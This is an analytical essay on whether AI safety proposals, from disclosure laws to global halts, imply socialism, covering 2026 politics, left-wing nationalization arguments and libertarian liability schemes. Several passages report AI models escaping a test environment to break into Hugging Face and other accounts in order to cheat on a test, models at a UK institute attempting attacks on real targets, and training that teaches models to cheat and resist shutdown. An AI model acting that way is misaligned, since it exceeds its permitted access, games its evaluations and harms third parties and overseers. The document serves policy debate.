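# Do AI safety proposals imply anti-capitalist or democratic-socialist commitments?

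## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI safety proposals are rules, laws or treaties meant to prevent large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. Some critics on the right say the stricter ones amount to socialism, and some writers on the left agree that these proposals lean toward socialism, and welcome this. Many safety advocates answer that they want to control one dangerous activity and take no side on who should own the economy.

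That activity is the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a few companies build. The feared harms range from large cyberattacks and engineered viruses to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, which are called existential risks. Much of the worry is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

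Some versions of the charge of socialism are more specific than others. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists safety with security, job protection and wealth-sharing among the reasons people always give for managing a powerful technology centrally, or even for state ownership of it. He is describing a historical pattern, which leaves open whether any particular safety rule fits it. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* makes a more specific charge, likening a pause proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders to India's "License Raj", the decades when Indian businesses needed state permits to operate and grow. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Leigh Phillips argues that organized labor and state regulation should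 confront the dangers of AI together. Phillips was arguing against others on the left, many of whom regard the alarm as exaggeration that benefits the industry.

### From disclosure to a global halt

Proposals at the mild end only require companies to tell the public what they are doing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, explains why it supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so it seemed better to make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, and report serious incidents, than to write detailed rules that might target the wrong risks. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in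 'unprecedented' hack* (2026). This scheme is milder than the state laws in one respect, because the review is voluntary, according to Senator Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

Amodei now favors going a step further, with compulsory testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft in the United States. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute (computing power, mostly specialized chips in data centers). They would test for four risks: dangerous ability in cyberattack, dangerous ability in biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds.

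Under a licensing system, a company may not proceed until the government agrees, whereas a testing law with a power to block lets it release its model unless the government objects. In practice the two can be similar, and a slow or hostile licensing office can have much the same effect as a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog survey of an earlier round of this debate, describes David Manheim's suggestion for an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small systems easily and watch new frontier models closely.

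Governments can also limit compute by capping the amount that anyone may use to train a single model, or by restricting who may buy the chips, as export controls on advanced chips already do. Amodei's threshold only decides which models need a test, whereas a cap would forbid training any model with more compute than the limit.

A pause, which some bills call a moratorium, is a halt of fixed or open length to developing AI beyond a stated level. Most serious versions are conditional, and the condition largely determines how long the pause lasts. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a pause that would last until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. That pause could end within a year or two, while one that lasted until somebody proved advanced AI safe might never end. Anthropic has made a weaker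 request, that the world should "have the option" of a temporary pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*.

A global halt is the strictest AI safety proposal. It requires a treaty, or at least an agreement among the countries able to build frontier AI, and a way to detect violations. Supporters often want a permanent halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence.

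The charge of socialism is stronger against stricter rules, so judging a global halt to be socialist does not settle whether a disclosure law is. The Daily Wire's critic condemns the pause but, in the same passage, accepts guardrails for the largest frontier models and for AI tools connected to biological laboratories.

### Regulation, taxation and ownership

In this report, capitalism means an economy in which private owners hold most productive assets and run them for profit in markets. Anti-capitalism is the view that another system should replace capitalism, which is a stronger position than wanting to regulate or tax it. Democratic socialists want to use elections to replace capitalism with social ownership or democratic control of major productive assets. Social democrats leave most firms in private hands and use taxes, public services, labor law and regulation to change market outcomes.

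American usage blurs the last two. Politicians and voters in the United States often call a large welfare state "democratic socialism". In that sense, the claim about AI is easier to defend but less interesting, since it is unsurprising that people who support regulation are comfortable with it. The contested claim is that AI safety leads to a change in who owns or controls production, and "socialism" has that meaning from here on.

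The owner of a company can normally decide how to use it, keep its profits and sell it. A regulation limits how the owner can use it. For example, Amodei's testing rule would let Anthropic's shareholders keep their shares and profits but stop them from releasing a model that had failed the tests.

A tax takes part of a company's profit and leaves most of its decisions alone. Amodei writes that if AI permanently lowers the demand for human labor, governments may need to support many people's incomes, and could pay for that by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Those taxes would serve to share out wealth. Economists also recommend taxes for a purpose closer to safety, which is to make companies pay for externalities, the costs that fall on people outside a transaction.

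In a transfer of ownership, the asset itself changes hands. Senator Sanders, for example, has proposed a sovereign wealth fund for AI, a state-owned investment fund that would give the public a stake in the industry. Even this need not be anti-capitalist, because a government can buy shares in a private firm and then behave like any other shareholder. Writing from the far left on the World Socialist Web Site, Evan Blake attacks the plan in *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026) as a state bailout that would tie Washington to the companies' inflated valuations.

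The boundaries blur at the extremes. A 100 percent tax on profits would make owning a company financially worthless. Nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of companies, also has a "soft" version in which firms stay legally private but officials direct them closely, and heavy enough regulation can have the same effect. Judging a bill therefore means asking who would make the main decisions and who would keep the profits once it took effect, as well as whether it mentions ownership.

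### Three meanings of "imply"

People who say that AI safety implies socialism may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The logical claim is that nobody can consistently support the safety proposal and reject socialism. One coherent position that does both is enough to refute it. For example, someone could believe that private owners should run everything for profit except activities with a serious chance of killing millions of bystanders, and that frontier AI is such an activity. That person may be wrong about AI, but the view is consistent. To defend the logical claim, a critic would have to show that any principle strong enough to justify restricting AI would equally justify taking over banks, farms and power stations. A list of capitalists who support AI safety does not settle the matter, because people can hold inconsistent beliefs, though a long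 list is some reason to doubt the claim.

A supporter's reasons matter here as much as the policy. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) argues both that the companies admit they are losing control of the technology and that the future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The first reason would apply just as well to a government laboratory that had lost control of its models, while the second would apply even to a perfectly safe product if the same few people owned it. A voter can support the pause for the first reason without accepting the second.

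If a pause did imply socialism, a socialist could use that to argue for the pause and a conservative could use it to argue against it. Their agreement that the link exists would be weak evidence that it does, since each has a use for the claim.

On the practical reading, the proposal cannot work without a change in who owns or controls the economy, whatever its supporters believe. This is a claim about enforcement, so the useful evidence is the wording of bills and treaties, the record of other dangerous technologies, and economic models of how competing firms behave under different rules. The claim would gain support if every workable plan for a pause required the state to own the data centers or to decide what the rest of the economy may compute. A case in which a government controlled something equally dangerous just as strictly for decades, while private companies went on making it for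 profit, would count heavily against it. Amodei proposes civil aviation as such a case, but adds that the most powerful systems may before long look less like aircraft and more like weaponizable nuclear materials, and would then need more aggressive measures. This weakens the comparison for the systems that the proposals would restrict most.

The political claim is that support for AI restrictions in fact strengthens socialist programs. It could be true even if the logical and practical claims were both false. For example, a senator might win votes by warning about rogue AI and then use that influence to promote public ownership of another industry. Surveys, voting records and the make-up of coalitions can help test this claim, but finding socialists among the supporters of a pause is not enough, because they may have been socialists already and gained nothing from supporting it. Better evidence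 would be that safety campaigns brought new voters or seats to candidates who want social ownership, or that legislatures added social ownership clauses to safety bills. Evidence against the claim would be that safety laws pass with votes from across the political spectrum and leave the rest of economic policy unchanged, or that they make the largest private firms richer.

Several critics on the right expect that last result and warn of regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of making a case to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. A law that did that seems unlikely to advance social ownership as well. The License Raj comparison is an attempt to combine the two complaints,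 since in The Daily Wire's account the permits of a socialist state became an advantage for big business. Even if that describes India fairly, a system in which protected private firms keep their profits differs from the one democratic socialists say they want.

### How the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share AI models and code. No person had directed them to do it. OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test, ABC News reported. A week later OpenAI added that its agent had also got into accounts on four other services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then reported incidents of their own.

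How alarming these incidents were is disputed. Juan Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, points out that in the Anthropic and Meta cases the testers had connected the models to the internet by mistake, and blames human error. Londoño grants that the OpenAI case was a stronger example of lost control, but concludes that companies should build better test environments and keep going, because a pause would take the lead away from those who defend computer systems. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the article argues against a pause without ever calling it socialist.

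Sanders drew the opposite conclusion. On August 10, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their companies' earlier promises to stop if capabilities outran safeguards and asking them to keep those promises. In early September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to impose a pause. The best-known democratic socialist in American politics was now also a spokesman for AI safety.

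On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's public policy chief asked for a national testing law, a power to block unsafe models, and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. None of these proposals concerns ownership. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, dared the companies to slow down on their own, and wrote that if they did not, "this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

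By mid-September, a democratic socialist senator and some of the richest men in the technology industry were all asking for slower AI development, though on very different terms. Republicans were split. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump dismissed the warnings and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium, while Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said development had to slow. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They already have a new proposal from Amodei to consider, a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build its successors, which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. Any bill they pass will still have to survive a presidential veto, and Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that to favor the lighter proposals.

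## The argument from the left that competition for profit makes AI unsafe

Several writers on the left hold that AI is dangerous largely because private companies are racing one another to build it. If they are right, disclosure and testing laws treat a symptom, and nobody can make AI safe without changing who owns or controls it. That would establish the practical version of the claim that AI safety implies socialism. The full argument has four steps:

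1. AI companies race one another for profit.
2. The race rewards neglect of safety, because caution costs time and money.
3. Companies will evade or weaken any rule that leaves the race in place.
4. Safety therefore requires changing who owns or controls AI.

Some people who make this argument stop short of the fourth step. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the journalist Garrison Lovely blame capitalism for much of what people fear about AI, but in their essays they propose milder remedies than public ownership. Two other writers called for nationalization in 2026.

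### Chiang on fear of AI as fear of capitalism

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries, keeps improving itself, and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields, destroying civilization along the way. Chiang thought this a good description of a technology startup, which also pursues one goal and would like to grow exponentially until it has no competitors left. The people who run companies can ask whether the goal is a good one, but he argued that capitalism does not reward them for doing so, and that they learn under capitalism to accept the market's judgment in place of their own.

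Chiang thought the fear of superintelligent AI was probably sincere but need not reflect a real threat, and he worried far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, so he was not arguing for AI safety. In the essay's closing lines, quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he asks companies "not to abandon capitalism completely, just to rethink the way they practice it", so he was not arguing for socialism either.

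In 2021 Chiang broadened the claim, telling the podcaster Ezra Klein that most fears about AI, and about technology in general, "are best understood as fears about capitalism". He asked listeners to imagine that the whole world worked like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. In such a world, he argued, people would worry much less about a new technology because losing a job to it would harm them less.

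Chiang's argument is convincing about jobs, his main example. It does not help with an engineered virus or an AI that nobody can control, which would be as deadly in Denmark as in the United States. Denmark also has private companies and markets, so it is an example of social democracy. But Chiang complained in the same interview that people are unable to question capitalism, and his own views may be more anti-capitalist than the example of Denmark suggests.

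Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, wrote the best-known reply to the 2017 essay. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander (2018) agreed that companies resemble dangerous AI. He argued that both are optimization processes, which push toward one measure of success and ignore whatever it leaves out. Evolution optimizes for reproduction in the same way, and politics for electability. People at Facebook know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligent AI might likewise understand human values and not act on them.

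Alexander thought Chiang was wrong to dismiss the danger because of the resemblance. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but that is no reason to think fusion power is impossible. He also said that the fear came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not from Silicon Valley, and that technology executives took it up later.

Some of Alexander's readers defended Chiang in the comments. One said Chiang was using AI only to illustrate what is wrong with capitalism, so he didn't need to prove AI harmless. That reading is generous, given what Chiang wrote about the threat. Another made the more useful point that the dangers of AI and capitalism can combine, because the organizations most likely to build a very powerful AI are companies that mostly want money, and they may give it the same aim.

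Alexander's account raises a problem for step 4, although he did not write it for that purpose. If capitalism and AI are separate optimization processes, replacing capitalism would leave AI just as hard to control, though it might change who was trying to control it and how rushed they were. Since politics is also on his list, a laboratory that answered to politicians would have a blind spot of its own. Its managers might, for example, release a risky model early because an election was coming.

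### From slowing AI down to nationalizing it

Unlike Chiang, Lovely (2024) took the risk of extinction seriously in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for Jacobin. Lovely wrote it partly to tell socialists that they were giving up their influence over AI by ignoring what future systems might do. Lovely argued that companies pursuing riches or glory impose risks on people who never agreed to bear them, and that market pressure will push those companies to hand more and more power to their AI systems.

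Lovely ends the article by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". The heading of its economics section, "Capitalism Makes It Worse", is more careful, since it is compatible with the view that AI might be dangerous under any system. The main policy Lovely presents is a slowdown, to give governments and the public time to decide how to use the technology.

Lovely has since called for stricter measures. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI development. Lovely's article *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomed the letter but said it did not go far enough. Lovely's book *Obsolete* came out in September. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the book treats the replacement of human workers as a problem of political economy and stresses that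 AI divides people in ways that do not match the usual party lines. Neither stopping AI nor slowing it would transfer property.

For most of this period, the organized left paid little attention to what AI might become able to do. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes a movement that had convinced itself that it should hate, mock and ignore AI. In August 2026, soon after the OpenAI hacks, a writer tried to change left-wing organizers' minds and made the argument up to step 4.

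This writer proposed "soft" nationalization, which would place government officials inside the AI companies with the power to stop dangerous work, an arrangement like the one the United States has with its weapons contractors. If that was not enough, only a publicly owned laboratory should be allowed to develop frontier AI. On safety, the writer argued that current laws are too weak to have prevented the hacks, and that Washington could not credibly negotiate a slowdown with China unless it controlled its own laboratories. When skeptics asked whether the writer wanted President Trump to control AI, the writer answered that Trump already did in practice, so the real choice was between democratic control and control by the president alone.

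Spencer Ackerman also called for nationalization in October, but with a different argument. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. He attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is a harsh description of a threshold for government action. The better complaint is that a company was drafting the law that would govern it. He adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or inflating a financial bubble, and that neither is a reason to trust them.

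Neither of Ackerman's complaints depends on competition. Both would apply equally to a single private monopoly with the same weapon, so he doesn't need steps 1 and 2. A conservative could also accept his comparison with weapons of mass destruction, because capitalist countries already keep their nuclear weapons under state control, which is not generally considered socialist.

### Profit and the other reasons to race

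The evidence that AI companies are racing each other is strong. Lovely reports that when Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its chatbot Bard, which its own employees had called "a pathological liar". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Lovely that he saw a dangerous race between companies. The executives seem to agree. Anthropic's request for a national testing law makes sense if a company that slows down alone falls behind.

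It is less clear that profit is the reason. A developer at a leading laboratory wrote to Lovely that the people in charge mostly expect AI to make money unnecessary, and seek profit mainly to raise funds. Investors then press for more profit. OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build human-level AI when researchers could be laughed at for stating that goal, and it was not an obvious way to get rich. Some people in the field want glory. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of one of the main training methods, said that creating superintelligence would be the greatest intellectual achievement of all time.

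Profit explains the size and speed of the AI race better than it explains why it began. Corporations invested more than $600 billion in the industry between 2020 and 2022, and they probably would not have spent this much for glory.

One reply to Lovely's article was that states race too. The Soviet Union, which was not capitalist, built nuclear and biological weapons. In China, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities and provides some of its funding. Lovely answered that a firm can raise its profits dramatically by replacing workers, while a government also has to think about stability and popular support. A government is also more likely to pay for reducing a risk that falls on everybody. Another reader added that officials who buy computers with public money do not personally collect the returns, so they have less reason to buy a great many.

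The first critic then conceded that capitalism probably speeds up AI development, but thought the effect was too small to make intervening in the economic system useful. Nobody in the exchange measured the effect, which would be hard to do because the leading laboratories are all companies and there is no state-run laboratory of the same rank for comparison.

Step 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Profit speeds up the race, but some of the race would continue without it, and that part could be the more dangerous one. The August 2026 writer argues that the state should take control of advanced models, citing a CIA director's comparison of them to nuclear weapons. But during the Cold War, states treated the power of nuclear weapons as a reason to build thousands more.

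### Neglect of safety with and without a profit motive

Companies in a race are tempted to cut corners. A Google researcher told Lovely that big companies were in such a rush to win market share that they saw safety as "a kind of silly distraction". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, doubted that good intentions matter much under such intense competition. The August 2026 writer describes the OpenAI hacks as negligence of this sort. OpenAI did not monitor its models' written reasoning, though it could have done so fairly cheaply, and it learned of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face.

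Within days, a government agency had made a similar mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has no shareholders and doesn't compete for market share. Lovely reports in *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* that the institute lost control of Anthropic and OpenAI models during a test in late July, and that some of them tried to attack real targets. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that the institute had tested the models in the same way as the companies, without fully watching them in real time.

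The institute behaved better afterwards. It quickly published a detailed account and promised not to run such tests again without live monitoring and a way to stop the agent. According to Martin, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been as explicit. One incident is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a public body makes the same errors as a company but has less reason to defend them.

The models in the British test still came from companies in a race, so someone could blame the race for the models' behavior. Lovely gives a more technical explanation, that rewarding models for completing tasks makes them more capable but also teaches them to cheat. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, told Lovely that OpenAI had probably given its models little practice at letting people shut them down in the middle of a task, because the company did not care about that. Ladish also said that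 nobody can reliably steer what goals a model picks up in training. A more careful laboratory could give its models more shutdown practice, but it would not know how to steer their goals any better than OpenAI does.

In the essay for organizers, the August 2026 writer attributes misalignment to the arms race between firms and says it is probably not a fact about the technology itself. In a note to readers from the AI safety movement, however, the writer concedes that misalignment could come from a straightforward technical failure, and that a democratically governed AI would still be quite bad if it were technically misaligned. Public ownership might give people more time to look for a technical solution, but only if the new owner was willing to wait for one.

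### Rules against a rich industry

Supporters of step 3 can point to several defeats. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. In Jacobin, Lovely blamed the veto on a pressure campaign by the technology industry. Lovely also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, but by that November Altman was saying that current models were fine and that heavy regulation would probably be unnecessary for a couple more generations.

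OpenAI's founders tried to restrain the profit motive from inside the company. Altman said in 2021 that they had been very nervous about an incentive to make unlimited profit. They put a nonprofit board in charge, with a legal duty to humanity instead of to investors. In November 2023 the board fired Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and most of the staff threatened to accept. Altman was back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. Lovely reported that in October 2025 regulators agreed, with some conditions, to let OpenAI remove its profit caps and restructure as a for-profit company.

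The episode suggests that investors and staff can overrule the people who hold formal authority over a laboratory. It was not a clean test of safety against profit, since later reporting found that the directors had acted mainly because they did not trust Altman. The board lost because the staff were ready to leave, and the staff of a nationalized laboratory could leave too, perhaps for another country. This counts against the conclusion a socialist may draw, that half measures fail and only full public ownership will work.

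The industry also loses sometimes. Microsoft lobbied unsuccessfully to keep general-purpose models like ChatGPT out of the European Union's AI Act. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says facial recognition looked inevitable in 2018, and many places have since banned it. California later passed the disclosure law that Anthropic supported. That law is milder than SB 1047, so regulation in California is better described as "weakened" than "defeated".

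The industry's power is an awkward reason to nationalize it, because the companies would presumably fight nationalization much harder than a testing law. A supporter of nationalization can reply that its advocates would only have to win once. Regulation leaves a rich opponent in place to fight every later amendment, while a company that the state has bought out no longer has shareholders to pay for lobbyists. This is a fair point about what happens after nationalization, but it does not make nationalization more likely to happen.

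Rules can also change what is profitable. Martin proposes that whoever owns an AI agent should be liable for what it does, much as parents are responsible for badly behaved small children. Companies would still compete, but carelessness would cost them money. Martin admits that this would be hard to put into practice. A company also cannot pay compensation for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or kills the people it would owe.

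### The missing premise

Even if the first three steps are true, step 4 does not follow. Competition tempts trucking firms to keep tired drivers on the road, and governments respond by limiting driving hours, not by taking over the firms. Someone who accepts step 3 believes that limits of this kind would fail for AI, but that failure would not be evidence for any other remedy. To support public ownership, the argument also needs the premise that a public owner would stop when necessary.

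The most persuasive version of the premise goes roughly as follows. Frontier AI develops fast and out of public view, so a regulator usually learns of a danger after the company does. Rules cover only what their drafters thought to include, and the company's owner decides everything else. The people with the most to gain from continuing development therefore make many of the most important decisions, and their growing wealth helps them resist new rules. A public laboratory with no shareholders, no domestic rival and a charter that put safety first would have much less to gain from continuing. The government, as its owner, could also order it to stop without first passing a law.

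The August 2026 writer points out that New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act do not require companies to monitor unreleased models they use internally, and that the OpenAI hacks came from models being tested. A legislature could close this gap with an amendment, but it would probably find the next one the same way, after something had gone wrong.

Whether a public owner has less to gain depends on what the public gets out of owning. The August writer opposes the sovereign wealth fund that Senator Sanders has proposed, because a government that paid for social programs out of AI profits would find it hard to slow the industry down. The same objection applies to any public ownership meant to share out the profits, and socialists often want public ownership for that purpose. Jacobin's *Democratize AI or Make the AI Oligarchy an Inevitability*, for instance, argues that AI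 could serve workers but that it "depends on who owns the robots". Public ownership for the sake of safety would have to leave the state free to give up the income, which is hard to reconcile with relying on that income to promote equality.

A second difficulty is that a single American laboratory would still have Chinese competitors, and only an agreement between the two countries could end that race. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes an agreement that would let each country audit the sites holding nearly all of the other's chips, at least 98.5 percent of them in China's case. Yudkowsky told Lovely that he wanted all AI hardware in a limited number of internationally supervised data centers, under rules that would bind governments, militaries and the CIA as well as companies.

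Private companies could operate under a deal like that if inspectors can verify it, and if they can't, state laboratories would have the same reason to cheat. The August writer is right that Washington must be able to make its own laboratories comply before it can promise anything to Beijing, but inspectors and the power to shut down data centers might be enough to make them comply.

Much of the premise's appeal is that somebody inside the laboratory would see the danger early and could halt the work. Soft nationalization would provide this while leaving the shares in private hands. A law that required testing and let the state block dangerous work would also provide it, to a lesser degree. The word "controls" in step 4 covers all of these arrangements. Step 4 is plausible if the word means only that the state can stop dangerous work, and many capitalists already accept that. But the first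 three steps do not support step 4 if "controls" means social ownership.

Under full ownership, much would also depend on who was in office. The August writer points out that since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so a charter might not protect a national laboratory from the White House. The writer suggests that the project might need an enlarged Supreme Court. Without one, Trump would currently decide whether a nationalized laboratory should stop, and he dismissed the warnings about AI in September.

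## The free-market argument for restricting AI, and the objection that AI is too large to be an exception

A person can want AI development stopped without blaming profit, competition or private ownership for the danger. Some who want it stopped are libertarians, who think government should do little beyond protecting people and their property. They argue that a company that builds dangerous AI wrongs everyone it puts at risk, much as a thief wrongs the people he steals from.

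The best-known version of this argument comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), Soares addressed the complaint that people who call for an AI shutdown believe in free markets except when a market makes them uncomfortable.

### Soares's argument for apocalypse insurance

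Soares begins with the saying that your right to swing your fists ends where my nose begins. A libertarian can object to being punched by a neighbor without making an exception to libertarianism. Pollution is a harder case. If the neighbor's factory emits lead dust that threatens a child's health, hiring armed men to close it could start a small war, so many libertarians would make the owner pay for the damage. If the bill is high enough, the owner will find another metal or a way to contain the dust, and no official has to choose between them.

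Holding owners liable for harm works only if they can pay. A company with $1 billion in assets can lose at most $1 billion, however much harm it does, and limited liability protects whatever else its shareholders own. Soares calls this a subsidy for risk. He describes the result as "theft with extra steps", because the owners keep the gains if a gamble succeeds and strangers bear most of the loss if it fails.

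The usual remedy is liability insurance. If a hundred people each have a 1 percent chance of doing ten times more damage than they could pay for, each can put about a tenth of his wealth into a common fund. On average, the fund will cover the one who has the accident. Insurers also have reasons to prevent accidents. The Institute for Law & AI describes them as private regulators because safer customers cost them less, and cites car insurers that offer safety training and driving monitors.

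Insurance would give an AI company no reason to guard against an accident that would kill everybody, because an insurer would charge very little for a policy when nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares concludes that the company should instead pay each person it endangers, in advance, in exchange for being allowed to take the risk. He compares this to air travel. Everyone who lives under a flight path has a tiny chance of dying in a crash, and a strict libertarian could bill the airlines a tiny amount for it. An AI company that could not afford its bill would have to reduce the risk or stop.

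"Insurance" is a loose name for this, since payment is due whether or not anything goes wrong. But the same rule applies to lead dust, airplanes and AI, so Soares can support it without making an exception for AI.

### The price of a one-in-a-thousand risk

Soares did not name a price, but governments already put one on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Economists derive such figures from people's choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job, so the figure is not a price at which anyone could buy a particular person's life. In an example from the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Rethinking the Value of Life*, a worker who wants at least $100 to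 accept an additional 1-in-100,000 chance of death implicitly values his life at $100 divided by 0.00001, or $10 million.

Now suppose that a company wants to train a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 340 million people in the United States. At the official value, it would owe:

- for each person, 0.001 × $14.2 million = $14,200
- for everyone, $14,200 × 340 million = about $4.8 trillion

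A family of four would receive $56,800 before the training began. The total for all Americans would be roughly a sixth of what the US economy produces in a year. Paying all eight billion people in the world at the American rate would cost the company about $114 trillion, close to a year of world output, though officials in poorer countries use much lower values.

Other assumptions give very different prices. A commenter on *Apocalypse insurance* valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, used a forecast that AI had a 0.38 percent chance of causing an apocalypse before 2100, and spread the cost over 77 annual payments. Each payment came to about $100 billion, which the largest technology companies could probably afford together. The risk is nearly four times the one in the example above, yet the total bill is about a fifteenth of the $114 trillion. The commenter acknowledged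 counting only lost output, not the value of the lives themselves. Libertarian principles do not settle which method is right, and the choice could determine whether a company can afford to pay or has to close.

The method does not work for large risks. The same multiplication gives a price of $1.42 million for a 10 percent chance of death, and many people would refuse that offer. Economists use the value of a statistical life only for small changes in risk, because the payment a person demands tends to rise faster than the risk, and at some point no payment is enough, since the dead cannot use money. Another commenter would have accepted a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but said that if he already had $50 million he would refuse the same risk at any price. Since an AI company would need everyone to agree, one person who refused every offer could stop it.

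The method also weighs deaths only by their expected number. It treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 340 million people in the country the same as the certain deaths of 340,000 people on the roads, even though the country would survive the road deaths.

If Soares is right that the danger from AI is very high, "pay or stop" therefore amounts to "stop". The option to pay would matter only to a developer who could show that its risk was tiny, and Soares admits that assessing the risk is a big question. He suggests large prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen. But a person who correctly bet on extinction could never collect the winnings, so these markets would probably underestimate the risk.

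A company might also find a way to pay without giving anything up. Soares would let AI companies make some of their payments out of the future value of their technology. A commenter imagined that OpenAI planned to keep 10 percent of the universe and leave humanity the rest. It could offer to keep 9 percent instead, call the debt settled, and go on as before. Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified. He had meant to make the theoretical point that putting other people's lives at risk without being able to pay for the damage is an indirect form of theft.

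### From a price to a halt

Soares wants states to enforce a global shutdown of AI development until people understand what they are doing. He calls governments a last resort. He spent years on technical research partly because he did not expect government intervention to work, and turned to governments when the research did not succeed. He would prefer that nobody trade with companies that refuse to pay for their risks. He thinks the world has no way to arrange that, but it does have states, and alliances of states have had some success in controlling nuclear weapons.

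Unlike a price, a halt stops even developers who can pay. To favor a halt over a price, a libertarian has to believe either that no developer could afford the price or that nobody could collect it. Soares believes both. Someone who accepted his principle but put the risk at 0.38 percent might charge the companies and let them continue.

Several writers have proposed market rules that would restrict AI without halting its development. In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes one such rule for "foom", slang for an AI suddenly becoming much more powerful. Courts usually hold drivers liable only for carelessness, but they make people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers pay for any harm, however careful they were. Hanson would apply this stricter standard to AI, add punitive damages for harms that might escape a penalty, and require developers to carry insurance. A response to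 Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, suggests making the most ambitious laboratories insure against damages of about $10 billion to $100 billion. Its author first thought Hanson's plan amounted to a near-total ban, but later considered it a modest improvement on any likely ban or pause.

An insurer could pay out $100 billion but could not cover the end of civilization, so a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI recommends heavy penalties for near misses. If an AI system did limited harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger danger. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might qualify if a court agreed that it could easily have been much worse. The rule would need only courts to enforce it and would leave the laboratories in private hands, but it would depend on a near miss coming before the catastrophe.

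### Disagreements among libertarians

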